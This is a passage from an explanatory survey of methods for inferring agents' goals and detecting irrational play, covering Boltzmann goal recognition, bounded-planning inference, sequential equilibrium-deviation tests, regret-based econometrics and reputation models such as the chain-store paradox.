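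This happens because the formula adds 1 to e<sup>β*d*</sup>. For Gate A, e<sup>0</sup> is 1, so adding 1 halves the score. For Gate B, e<sup>4</sup> is about 55, so adding 1 hardly changes the score. As the traveller wastes more time, both exponentials grow, and adding 1 reduces Gate A's score by less.

A formula by Mor Vered and co-authors fails in a different way. For each goal, it divides the time of the fastest route by the time of the fastest route that includes the observed actions. Wasted time lowers this ratio faster for a nearby goal than for a distant one. Once the traveller has wasted more than four minutes, the formula ranks Gate B as the most likely goal, although she has never walked towards it.

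Masters and Sardina correct the first formula by removing the added 1, so that the score becomes e<sup>-β*d*</sup>. A detour that increases *d* by the same amount for every goal then multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. They also lower β when the agent behaves erratically, which brings the probabilities closer together.

To decide how far to lower β, they calculate Vered's ratio for each goal and take the highest as their rationality measure. The measure is 1 unless the agent's actions are inefficient for every goal on the list. They then set β to the measure raised to the power γ, a number chosen by the user. A higher γ makes confidence fall faster as the measure drops.

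The table shows the probability of Gate A under each formula, with β = 1 for Ramírez and Geffner and γ = 2 for Masters and Sardina.

| Minutes wasted | Ramírez and Geffner | Vered and co-authors | Rationality measure | Masters and Sardina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 54.5% | 1.00 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 52.0% | 0.83 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 45.9% | 0.59 | 80.0% |

Masters and Sardina worked through two examples on a small grid with three possible goals. In one, the agent set off efficiently towards the first goal and then walked in circles. After ten loops, their formula lowered the probability of that goal from 98% to 34%, about one in three. Ramírez and Geffner's formula, with β at 0.1, raised it from 42% to 48%.

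In the other example, the agent zigzagged across the grid. The table shows the leading goal at five points on the path and that goal's probability under each formula.

| Point | Leading goal | Ramírez and Geffner (β = 1) | Masters and Sardina (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 2 | Third | 98.4% | 62.8% |
| 3 | Second | 60.5% | 38.9% |
| 4 | First | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| 5 | Third | 60.7% | 36.4% |

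A security system that acts when a goal's probability reaches 95% would have acted at three of these points under the older formula, twice for one goal and once for another. Under the new formula, it would have acted only at the first point, when the agent was still walking efficiently.

The new formula changes only how sure the observer is. It always ranks goals in the same order as Ramírez and Geffner's, so it doesn't identify more of them correctly. How much the original fault matters in practice is also debatable. *Expecting the unexpected*, a later version of the work, acknowledges that the odd results may become noticeable only when the agent is highly irrational. In the airport example, confidence rises by less than two percentage points, though the more serious problem is that it doesn't fall.

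The self-adjusting formula has two problems. The first is that its results depend on the unit of cost. The rationality measure is a ratio, so it is the same in minutes or seconds, but the cost difference changes with the unit. If the observer measures the airport routes in seconds, the formula still assigns Gate A a probability close to 1 after the agent has wasted ten minutes. Someone therefore has to choose a sensible scale for each use. The second problem is that the rationality measure covers the whole route, so an agent that wandered at first and then moved efficiently still counts as erratic. Masters and Sardina leave it to future work to find a way to restore confidence in such cases.

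### Updating β after each action

The Boltzmann model applies to single actions as well as whole routes. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is how much action *a* is worth to the agent in situation *s*, including its later consequences, the probability that the agent takes it is:

P(*a* | *s*) = e<sup>β*Q*(*s*, *a*)</sup> / (the sum of e<sup>β*Q*(*s*, *a'*)</sup> over every available action *a'*)

An observer can estimate β with Bayes' rule. After each action, the observer multiplies the probability of each value of β by the probability of the action given that value, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

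Suppose that an agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and that β is equally likely to be 0 or 3. An agent with β = 3 takes the bad action 4.7% of the time, and an agent with β = 0 takes it half the time. If the agent takes the bad action once, the probability that β = 3 becomes:

(0.5 × 0.047) / (0.5 × 0.047 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09

Confidence that an agent has β = 3 recovers more slowly than it falls. A good action is only 1.9 times as likely from an agent with β = 3 as from one that chooses at random. After one bad action, it takes four good ones in a row to bring the probability of β = 3 back above one half.

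A robot that shares a corridor with people could use these estimates to set its speed. Suppose the good action for a pedestrian is to stay on her own side and the bad one is to step into the robot's path. The robot drives at full speed only if there is less than a 10% chance that her next action is the bad one.

A robot with β fixed at 3 always puts this chance at 4.7%, so it would keep driving at full speed even after she had stepped into its path several times. A robot that estimates β starts at 27%, so it drives slowly. After four good steps, its estimate of the chance falls to 8% and it speeds up. If her first step is bad, the estimate rises to 46%, and she has to take seven good steps before it speeds up.

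A low β also widens the robot's predictions of where the pedestrian will go. The chance that she steps into the robot's path at least once in the next three steps is 14% if β is 3 and 88% if β is 0, so at low β the robot has to leave more room as well as slow down.

This caution is sensible even if the robot has misjudged her. She may be walking efficiently to a door that isn't in the robot's model. The low estimate of β then means only that the model predicts her badly, which is reason enough to be careful. A robot designed to help her would need to determine whether she was walking inefficiently or heading for a goal missing from its model.

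### When the goal is unknown too

The observer can estimate the goal in the same calculation. Suppose the pedestrian wants to reach either a door on the left or a door on the right. A step towards the door she wants is worth 1 to her, and a step towards the other is worth 0. At the start, the observer considers both doors equally likely, and both values of β equally likely.

| Steps observed | Probability of right-hand door | Probability that β = 3 |
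|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Right, right | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Right, left | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The first step changes the estimate of the goal but not of β, because a step to the right is a good action for one goal and a bad action for the other. The second step gives evidence about her rationality. If it goes the same way as the first, one goal explains both steps. If it goes the other way, at least one of the steps was a mistake whichever door she wants, so β is probably 0.

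The calculation requires the observer to know how much the right door is worth to her. In the Boltzmann model, her choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value between the options. Someone who picks the better of two options 95% of the time may be careful with little at stake or careless with a lot at stake. If the observer is wrong about the stakes by a factor of three, the estimate of β will be wrong by the same factor.

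This error is harmless as long as the stakes stay the same, because the predictions don't change. The observer also still ranks the options correctly. But an observer who mistakes the effect of high stakes for carefulness will trust the agent too much when the stakes fall.

### Mistakes that come from limited planning

In the Boltzmann model, mistakes happen at the moment of choice. Many real mistakes happen earlier, because the agent did not think far enough ahead to see what an action would lead to.

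*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in a simulated maze that wants a blue gem behind locked doors. Each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, but it should have collected two more keys first. Now it can't reach the gem.

An observer using the Boltzmann model works out that opening the door makes the blue gem unreachable, so it counts opening the door as evidence that the agent wants something else. But an agent that wanted the blue gem and planned only a few steps ahead might also open the door.

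Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model such an agent in three steps:

1. The agent sets a random limit on how many possible situations it will explore. Medium limits are the most common, and very high ones are rare.
2. It searches for a plan, usually exploring the most promising options first but sometimes choosing a less promising one.
3. When it reaches the limit, it follows the best partial plan it has found. It plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

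The observer's software keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action and replaces those that did badly. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached its end, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

The researchers tested this method on four kinds of simulated problem. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger to one of several places. Doors, Keys & Gems is the maze described above. In Block Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and in Intrusion Detection it attacks computer servers.

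They compared the method with two versions of a Boltzmann observer. The plain version calculated the value of actions by sampling situations at random. The "oracle" version was given in advance the situations the agents would visit and could concentrate on those, which would be impossible in live use. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after one quarter and three quarters of the agent's actions.

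| Problem | Possible goals | Limited planning | Plain Boltzmann | Oracle Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Block Words | 5 | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

The large lead over the plain Boltzmann observer is weak evidence about which model of mistakes is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the plain version mostly failed because it couldn't finish calculating the values of actions, except in Taxi. It did no better than guessing in the maze and in Intrusion Detection, but in Taxi it was the most accurate method after three quarters of the actions.

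The oracle version is a fairer test of the models. It was less accurate than the limited-planning method early on in three of the four problems, but more accurate later in all four. The limited-planning method's main advantages are that it identifies goals early and can handle large problems. In the maze, it averaged 0.86 seconds of computing per action, compared with 154 for the plain Boltzmann observer.

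The limited-planning method also gave the true goal a higher probability when it ranked that goal first. After three quarters of the actions in Intrusion Detection, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.87. The oracle version's average was only 0.53, although it ranked the true goal first every time. If an agent makes mistakes while planning and not at each action, a few actions that fit one plan are strong evidence for that plan.

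The researchers generated some of the test data with their own model of a limited planner, using the same settings as the observer, which gave their method an advantage. They also tried it on other data, including the actions of five people. After three quarters of the actions, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in Block Words. These results are encouraging, although five people is a small sample.

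In a pilot study, eight people watched agents in the maze and judged which gem each one wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planning method and at 0.51 with those of the oracle version. In one case, an agent picked up a key that suggested it wanted the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key it needed for the blue one. People changed their judgement to blue, but the Boltzmann observer still favoured yellow, because in its model an agent quite often undoes its own actions at random.

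Limited planning is only one source of mistakes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds two others: an agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, or may carry out an action it did not intend. In its experiments with the maze and with stacked blocks, the extended model explained people's judgements better than the alternatives did.

This matters most when the observer is trying to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine should not take people's failure to reach a goal as evidence that they never wanted it. An assistant that made this mistake in the maze would stop looking for a way to the blue gem just when the agent needed one.

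### Why bias is not noise

Random errors tend to cancel out over time, so an observer who expects them can wait for more data. If the agent is biased, more data can make the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

Suppose a woman wants to eat salad for lunch, but takes whatever is at eye level when she is in a hurry. The canteen puts burgers at eye level, and she is in a hurry four days out of five. An observer uses the Boltzmann model with β = 3 and thinks that her preferred lunch is worth 1 to her and the other 0. After a week of four burgers and one salad, the observer puts the odds that she prefers burgers at about 8,100 to 1.

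Estimating β as well doesn't solve the problem. The value that best fits her choices is about 1.4, which describes someone who prefers burgers and slips one day in five. With that value, the odds that she prefers burgers are only 64 to 1 after one week, but almost 17 million to 1 after four. An observer who ignored her choices would still think the two goals equally likely, which is closer to the truth.

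One solution is to learn the agent's habits from its earlier behaviour. The method by Elhadad and colleagues, which did well with biased agents in the simulated grid, trains a separate model for each possible goal on examples of the agent pursuing that goal. It then checks which model best predicts the agent's new actions. It does not require knowing whether those actions are efficient.

They also tested it on inefficient agents, which turned around unnecessarily before each action. The comparison method learned to reach each goal efficiently by trial and error, without seeing the agent's habits. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed goals and false identifications.

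The simplest version of the method, which directly copies the agent's actions, scored 0.84 when there were six possible goals and the first 30% of the agent's path was visible. The comparison method scored 0.57. With two goals and 10% of the path visible, the simplest version scored 0.80 and the comparison method 0.83. When the agents moved efficiently, the comparison method beat the simplest version in every test on the grid, although a more elaborate version did better than both with six goals. Learning an agent's habits therefore helps most when those habits are odd and there are many goals to tell apart.

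This approach needs examples in which the observer already knows what the agent wanted, which is information that behaviour alone could not provide. Such examples are easy to get in a simulation, where the researchers choose the goals, but much harder for a person whose goals are in doubt. The researchers trained and tested their method on artificial behaviour in fixed surroundings, so it is also unclear how well it would work if the agent's habits changed.

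### What a well-understood bias can reveal

A biased agent's goal can be easier to infer than a rational one's if the observer understands the bias. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who walks to the grocery through a park, only wants to get there quickly, and the park route takes a minute longer. Taking it is then a small mistake. The fastest routes to the grocery and to her workplace both start east.

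If she were perfectly rational, her first step would be east whether she was going to the grocery or to work. An observer who saw that step could only guess her destination, and would be right half the time if both were equally likely. But if the observer knows that she always goes north through the park to reach the grocery and east to reach work, they can tell her destination from her first step.

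Some evidence suggests that inefficient movement can also be easier for people to interpret. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments by Berkovitz in which observers often identified a goal quickly and correctly from movements that were far from optimal, and took longer with optimal ones. This may be because an efficient movement can fit several goals at first, while an exaggerated one points to a single goal. This explanation would not apply to inefficiency that favours no goal, such as walking in circles.

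The benefit depends on having the right model of the bias. If the observer mistakenly believes that the woman walks through the park on her way to work and east on her way to the grocery, they will infer the wrong destination from her first step every time. An observer who knew nothing about her habits and guessed would be right half the time. A detailed but mistaken model of someone's irrationality can therefore be worse than no model.

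The best test of such a model is whether it still predicts the agent's choices when circumstances change. If the canteen moves the salads to eye level and the burgers to another shelf, the woman will take salad every day. Someone who really preferred burgers and slipped at random one day in five would have a 0.03% chance of choosing salad five days in a row. An observer who can't rearrange the shelves has to wait until they are rearranged.

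## Detecting departures from equilibrium when the payoffs are known

The rules of poker fix what each result is worth, and an experimenter who pays volunteers in points knows what each choice earned them. In such settings, an observer can calculate what each player earned and would have earned by acting differently, without having to infer the player's goal from a list of candidates. If some player could earn more on average by switching to another action, play is not in Nash equilibrium.

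A single round proves little, because a good strategy sometimes loses through bad luck. The observer needs a test that separates bad luck from a lasting loss, and often needs the result before the game ends.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Most statistical tests are meant for a fixed amount of data. For example, a researcher decides to record 1,000 rounds and runs the test once at the end. At a 5% significance level, the test will raise a false alarm in about one such study in twenty. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) proposes a test of this kind. It resamples the recorded games to estimate how large a violation could arise by chance alone, and its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only as the number of games becomes very large.

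Someone monitoring a live game would rather check after every round and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but each extra check raises the probability of a false alarm. For a standard 5% test on normally distributed data, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 37% with 100, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue indefinitely.

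*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares checking a test repeatedly until it gives a significant result to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until one gives a significant result. The paper's test stays valid however often the observer checks it.

### Betting against equilibrium

The test first rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1. After each round, the observer takes one player and one alternative action and calculates:

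X = (the player's payoff) - (the payoff from the alternative, given what the others did)

X is negative if the alternative would have done better. In equilibrium no switch is profitable on average, so the average of X is at least zero for every player and every alternative.

The observer then calculates 1 - λX, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. This is an e-value, meaning it is never negative and averages at most 1 if play is in equilibrium. The observer keeps a running product of the e-values from all rounds.

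The total behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets every round that the alternative will do better, with λ setting the size of the bet. If play is in equilibrium, the bet is fair at best, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching a level *b* is at most 1/*b*, even if the game goes on for ever. The observer can therefore check after every round.

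There is one gambler for each action of each player. The observer raises an alarm when any gambler's wealth reaches the number of gamblers divided by α, which keeps the overall probability of a false alarm at or below α. The observer needs to know the payoffs, but not which equilibrium the players are supposed to be following.

### Rock against a random player

Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. One player always plays rock. The other, the uniform player, picks each action with probability one third. The table shows results for the gambler who bets that the uniform player should switch to paper, with λ = 0.5.

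| Uniform player's action | Payoff | Payoff from paper | X | 1 - 0.5X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 1 | -0.5 | 1.25 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | -1 | 1.5 |

The uniform player averages 0.5 a round and would gain another 0.5 by always playing paper. The two players have six actions between them, so with α = 0.05 the threshold is 6/0.05 = 120. The gambler's wealth typically grows by 23% a round and reaches the threshold in about 23 rounds.

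Only the uniform player could profit by deviating. The player who always plays rock would average 0.5 with any strategy against this opponent, so gamblers betting on that player's alternatives can't expect to gain. An observer who assumed that the player whose alternatives set off the alarm was irrational would pick the one following the equilibrium strategy.

Neither player is necessarily irrational. Against a uniform player, always playing rock does as well as any other strategy, though it would be a terrible strategy against someone who noticed. A player who knows nothing about the opponent can sensibly play uniformly, but that becomes harder to defend after 23 rocks in a row. The alarm shows that the two strategies don't form an equilibrium, but the observer needs other evidence to decide who is making a mistake.

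### How much to bet

The best λ depends on how profitable the deviation is. Let η be the average gain per round from switching. Gauthier and colleagues look for the λ that makes the gambler's wealth grow fastest in the worst case, and their argument has three steps:

1. Among all the ways that X could average -η, growth is slowest when X is always either 1 or -1, because large swings do the most damage to wealth that multiplies.
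2. For the average to be -η, X must then be -1 with probability (1 + η)/2 and 1 with probability (1 - η)/2.
3. The average growth in the logarithm of wealth is therefore (1 + η)/2 × log(1 + λ) + (1 - η)/2 × log(1 - λ), which is highest when λ = η.

In the rock example η is 0.5, so λ = 0.5 is the safest choice. Setting λ = 1 would be faster, because X is never positive in that game, and the gambler would reach 120 in about 13 rounds. But if the opponent played scissors just once while the uniform player played rock, X would be 1, and the gambler would lose everything and could never recover.

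The observer usually doesn't know η in advance, so the gambler divides the starting wealth evenly among all values of λ between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. The bets that suit the true η grow fastest and soon make up most of the total.

If the observer knows η and chooses λ accordingly, the average time to reach a threshold *b* is at most:

9(log *b* + log(1 + η))/η<sup>2</sup>

With the divided bet, the limit is:

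12(log *b* + log(4/η) + log 1.5)/η<sup>2</sup>

For the rock example these limits are 187 and 349 rounds, well above the 23 rounds that the test needs with λ = 0.5, so they are more useful for showing what detection time depends on than for estimating it. Detection time depends heavily on the size of the deviation and only weakly on the number of actions, which enters through a logarithm. If the opponent played rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, switching to paper would gain the uniform player 0.05 a round. With λ = 0.05, the alarm would take about 2,300 rounds, a hundred times as long as in the rock example.

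Mistakes that are rare but cause large losses are especially hard to detect. In the game with Risky and Safe, suppose that the column player chooses R 2% of the time and the row player always plays Risky. The row player would gain about one point a round by switching to Safe. Because the row player's payoffs run from -100 to 2, this is a gain of only 0.01 on the test's scale. With λ = η and α = 0.05, the test would take about 43,000 rounds to raise an alarm. Even with λ = 1 it would take about 1,100, and by then the row player would have lost more than 1,000 points by not switching.

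Some deviations are too small to be worth an alarm. To ignore gains below some tolerance, an observer can add that tolerance to X in every round. The guarantee against false alarms then covers any play within that tolerance of equilibrium.

### Results in simulated games

Gauthier and colleagues first simulated a game with two players and two actions each. They set α to 0.2, which gives a threshold of 20. When both players followed the equilibrium for 4,000 rounds, a false alarm occurred in 3 of 300 runs. The rate was this low partly because the bets were small (λ = 0.05). With λ = 0.4 it rose to 15%, still below the permitted 20%.

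They also tested a quicker version that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged deviations that are not real. It lowers the threshold when several gamblers do well at once. In this game, the threshold is still 20 for one gambler alone, but it drops to 10 each when two do well. When each player had a profitable deviation worth about 0.03 a round, this version was on average 1.15 times as fast.

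The difference between the quicker version and the stricter one matters only if the observer wants to know which deviations are real. If play is in equilibrium, every flagged deviation is false, so the quicker version also keeps the probability of any alarm at or below α.

A larger simulation had 20 players who each played rock-paper-scissors against all the others. Fifteen chose uniformly at random and five played rock 60% of the time. The researchers also tried a version of the test that used the first 50 rounds to choose the ten most promising of the 60 possible deviations, then tested only those on later rounds. The table shows the average number of rounds before an alarm.

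| | All 60 deviations | Ten most promising |
|---|---|---|
| Strict version | 2,025 | 1,438 |
| Quicker version | 1,248 | 802 |

The test mostly flagged the fifteen uniform players. Because rock was played so often, each of them could have gained about 0.053 a round by switching to paper. The five biased players could also have gained by switching, but only about 0.042, because each faced one fewer biased opponent. Gauthier and colleagues call this correct behaviour, since the test is meant to detect profitable deviations, not the players who made them profitable. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know whether a market is stable, but one who used the test to assign blame could easily accuse the wrong traders.

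### When behaviour changes during the game

The test assumes that players draw their actions from the same probabilities in every round and that any deviation is present from the start. Neither assumption holds for learning agents.

If the players leave equilibrium late, the alarm takes longer to sound after they leave, because the gambler has lost money by then. Suppose that both rock-paper-scissors players choose uniformly for 100 rounds and then one switches permanently to rock. With λ = 0.5, the gambler's wealth will typically have fallen to about 0.01 before the switch, and the alarm then takes about 45 more rounds instead of 23. After 1,000 uniform rounds, it would take about 240. A smaller bet loses less before the switch but gains more slowly afterwards.

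Change-point methods are older tests designed to detect a shift at an unknown time. Gauthier and colleagues distinguish their test from these, which suggests that an observer who expects an agent to change should use a different method or restart the test at intervals. However, each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Games with changing states

In many games an action affects what happens later as well as the immediate payoff. A footballer who passes backwards may lose ground now and score a minute later. To calculate the gain from an alternative action, the observer would have to work out how the rest of the match would have gone. Gauthier and colleagues consider this computationally intractable, so for such games they use an easier test of whether a player is following a specified policy, such as a previously computed equilibrium.

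After each action, the observer divides the action's probability under a suspected alternative policy by its probability under the specified policy. This ratio is also an e-value, because it averages 1 if the player is following the specified policy. The observer multiplies the ratios as before and raises an alarm when the product reaches the number of players divided by α.

The researchers tried this on a small football game played on a grid of 20 squares. In one sample match, the equilibrium policy had the attacker run towards the goal with probability 0.96 when the way was clear, and wait with probability 0.01. A timid version ran with probability about 0.1 and waited with probability about 0.44. For an attacker who mixes in 10% of the timid policy, each wait multiplies the total by about 5.3 and each run multiplies it by 0.91. The threshold was 20, so two waits close together are enough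 to raise an alarm.

The time to detection grew roughly in proportion to 1/ε<sup>2</sup>, where ε is the share of timid play. In a second game, a predator chased its prey on a larger grid and the observer did not know ε. The observer averaged over several candidate values, and detection time followed the same pattern. The researchers fitted the theoretical curve to the data at one point, so both results show only how detection time changes with ε.

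A computed equilibrium often gives some actions a probability of exactly zero, so a single slip would immediately trigger an alarm. The researchers avoided this by mixing 5% random play into the policy. Anyone monitoring people would need to make a similar allowance.

Unlike the payoff test, this one identifies the player who departed from the policy. But it only detects the departure, so it will also flag a player who has found a better strategy or who follows a different equilibrium.

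### Testing a player's record for one strategy

*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2025) also checks whether a player is following a specified strategy, but it uses a fixed amount of data and doesn't require a guess about what else the player might be doing. One part of the test checks whether the player chooses each action as often as the strategy requires, and the other checks whether the order of the choices is predictable. The second part is needed because someone who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation chooses each a third of the time, but an opponent who noticed the pattern could win every round.

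The first part, a chi-squared test, compares how often the player chose each action with how often the strategy would choose it. The second counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same action. A player who chooses uniformly at random for 50 rounds will produce about 34 runs, while one who rotates through the actions will produce 50. Each part uses half the permitted false-alarm rate, and the test rejects the strategy if either part rejects it.

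Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. It rejected uniform random play at the 5% level for 195 of them (39%). Of these, 168 failed only the runs test, 17 failed only the chi-squared test and 10 failed both. An observer who counted only how often people chose each action would have missed most of the departures.

Ganzfried concludes that the other 305 people were following the uniform strategy. This is too strong, since 50 rounds are too few to detect small departures. Someone who independently chose rock 40% of the time and the other actions 30% each would fail the chi-squared part only about 8% of the time. A rejection also doesn't show that a person was irrational. These people were trying to beat the computer. If the computer chose uniformly at random, no pattern of play could lower their expected payoff, and if its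 choices followed a pattern, departing from uniform play may have been the right response.

The test is more useful as a check before trying to exploit an opponent. In Ganzfried's procedure, a player follows the equilibrium for a set number of rounds, then tests the opponent's record and starts exploiting only if the test rejects equilibrium play. This reduces the risk of trying to exploit a weakness the opponent doesn't have. The player must run the test only once, because repeating it after every round would raise the rate of false alarms again. Other methods adjust exploitation gradually as confidence grows.

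### When part of the payoff is hidden

Outside games and experiments, the observer often knows the rules but not what the players value. In search advertising, for example, advertisers bid for places beside the search results and pay if the user clicks. The search company can calculate how many clicks any other bid would have brought and what they would have cost, but it doesn't know what a click is worth to the advertiser.

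In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) estimate that value without assuming the advertisers are in equilibrium. They assume only that each advertiser learns well enough to have little regret, meaning that no single fixed bid would have earned it much more over the whole period.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks a day for an extra 80, or 4 per extra click. A lower bid would have lost 20 clicks and saved 50, or 2.50 per lost click. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between 2.50 and 4 to the advertiser.

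Now suppose that the 20 extra clicks would have cost only 40, as can happen when an advertiser keeps changing its bid. Passing them up implies that a click is worth at most 2 to the advertiser, but paying for the clicks it could have given up implies that a click is worth at least 2.50. No fixed value fits both. If a click is worth 2.25, the advertiser would have earned 5 a day more from either alternative. At any other value, one of the alternatives would have earned it more than 5 a day extra. The smallest regret that explains the bids is therefore 5 a day.

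Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to a week of data from nine advertiser accounts on Bing. All nine changed their bids often, which suggests that they used bidding software. For each advertisement, the researchers chose the value that minimised relative regret, which is the share of the best fixed bid's payoff that the advertiser gave up.

Regret was close to zero in about 30% of cases and spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% in the rest. The average bid was around 60% of the estimated value, so the advertisers seem to have bid well below what a click was worth to them.

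Nekipelov and colleagues interpret high regret as a sign that the bidding software was still learning. One advertisement they examined supports this, since its regret was high while the advertiser was raising its bid, perhaps as an experiment. But the method assumes that the value of a click stayed the same all week. If it changed, sensible bids could look like mistakes. The researchers suggest this explanation for the few advertisements whose bids seemed to exceed the value of a click.

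Choosing the value that minimises regret also makes every advertiser look as rational as possible. If an advertiser always bids too much by mistake, the estimated value will be too high and the estimated regret will be zero. This choice is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers cannot avoid. The method usually gives a unique estimate, but that estimate can still be wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied a similar rule to 120 bidders, and a single value minimised regret for all but one of them.

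### Rational players outside equilibrium

In an equilibrium, each player responds best to what the others actually do, which requires both rationality and correct expectations. In Chicken, two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both go straight and crash. Each chose the best response to a wrong expectation. If both keep making the same prediction after several crashes, it becomes reasonable to question their reasoning as well as their information.

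The payoff test can also mistake cooperation for a departure from equilibrium. It compares actions one round at a time, but players who meet repeatedly may give up a gain today to keep a partner tomorrow. For example, two players may always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each would stop if the other defected. If they care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last, this can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

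In any single round, however, defecting would raise a player's payoff from -1 to 0, a gain of one third when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With λ = 1/3, α = 0.05 and four actions in total, the alarm would sound after 42 rounds of uninterrupted cooperation. A player who treated the alarm as evidence of an irrational partner, or as a signal to start punishing, would end an arrangement that was working well for both.

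In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform player can act on the alarm without knowing why the opponent keeps playing rock. Paper would have won every round so far, but the reason affects whether it will win the next one, because an opponent who was only pretending to be careless can switch to scissors.

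## Telling irrationality from pretence

The methods described so far mostly assume that the agent is not trying to mislead the observer. An agent that knows someone is watching can have good reasons to look irrational, and its deliberate mistakes may look exactly like real ones.

### Why it can pay to look irrational

A threat works only if the other side believes it, and a rational player has no reason to carry out a threat that has already failed if doing so would leave them worse off. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a person who seems unable to weigh the consequences can therefore make believable threats that a sensible person could not.

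Seeming slightly reckless may be enough to make an opponent back down. In Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, a driver who expects the other to go straight with probability *s* earns -*s* on average by swerving and 1 - 11*s* by going straight, so swerving is better once *s* is above 10%. A driver who seems even 11% likely to go straight should therefore make the other swerve, unless the other is trying the same trick.

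Reinhard Selten, another economist, described a longer version of the problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has shops in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to open. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it opens, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

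In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so a rational chain shares the market. The 19th competitor knows this, so it knows that a price war in its own town would not deter the 20th. It therefore opens too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 competitors open, and the chain earns 40.

Selten found this logic correct but unconvincing. If the chain threatened to fight in the first 17 towns and all the competitors there believed it, the chain would earn 91. Even if it had to fight ten of them before the rest gave up, it would earn 41.

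### A small chance of an irrational opponent

Three 1982 papers, written by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson in different combinations, resolved the paradox by assuming that the competitors are slightly unsure about the chain. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its owner fights every competitor, however much money that loses. Economists would call such an owner a commitment type, meaning a player who always behaves in one fixed way.

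A rational chain now has a reason to fight in the early towns, because competitors may mistake it for the commitment type. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson describe in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, the first 14 competitors stay out if the payoffs are Selten's and there is a 1% chance that the chain is the commitment type. A rational chain then earns 82 on average, about twice as much as before.

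No price war happens in those 14 towns, so the competitors learn nothing about the chain's owner. When a reputation works, observers may get no evidence about whether the agent deserves it.

Pretence can also help both sides. All four economists together studied the Prisoner's Dilemma played for a fixed number of rounds. They supposed that one player might be committed to "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. They proved that this possibility limits the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on how likely the player is to be committed to tit for tat but not on the length of the game, so in a long game both players cooperate most of the time. A player who exposed the other's pretence early would end cooperation that benefits both.

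### How quickly a reputation grows

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that a player who keeps imitating a commitment type will soon get its way, whichever equilibrium the players are in. For the chain store, the argument has three steps:

1. A competitor opens only if it thinks the chance of a price war is one half or less.
2. If the chain fights, it has done what the commitment type was certain to do. Bayes' rule divides the probability of the commitment type by the probability that the competitor gave to a price war. Dividing by one half or less means that the probability at least doubles.
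3. From 1%, the probability rises to at least 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64% after six price wars. The next competitor therefore expects a price war and stays out.

A chain that always fights will face at most six price wars. It earns 5 in each of the other 14 towns, so it gets at least 70.

The limit rises slowly as the starting probability falls. If the competitors see a one-in-a-million chance of a commitment type, the chain may have to fight 19 times, which is too many for a chain with 20 towns. The limit also rises if competitors must be surer of a fight before they yield. If they yielded only when at least 90% sure, the limit for a 1% starting probability would be 43.

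The competitors' decisions depend on what they expect the chain to do, not on why it does it. If they are sure that a rational chain would also fight, a price war is no evidence of irrationality, and the probability that the chain is the commitment type stays at 1%. They still stay out, because they expect a fight either way. The chain's reasons start to matter in the last town, where a rational chain would share the market and the commitment type would fight.

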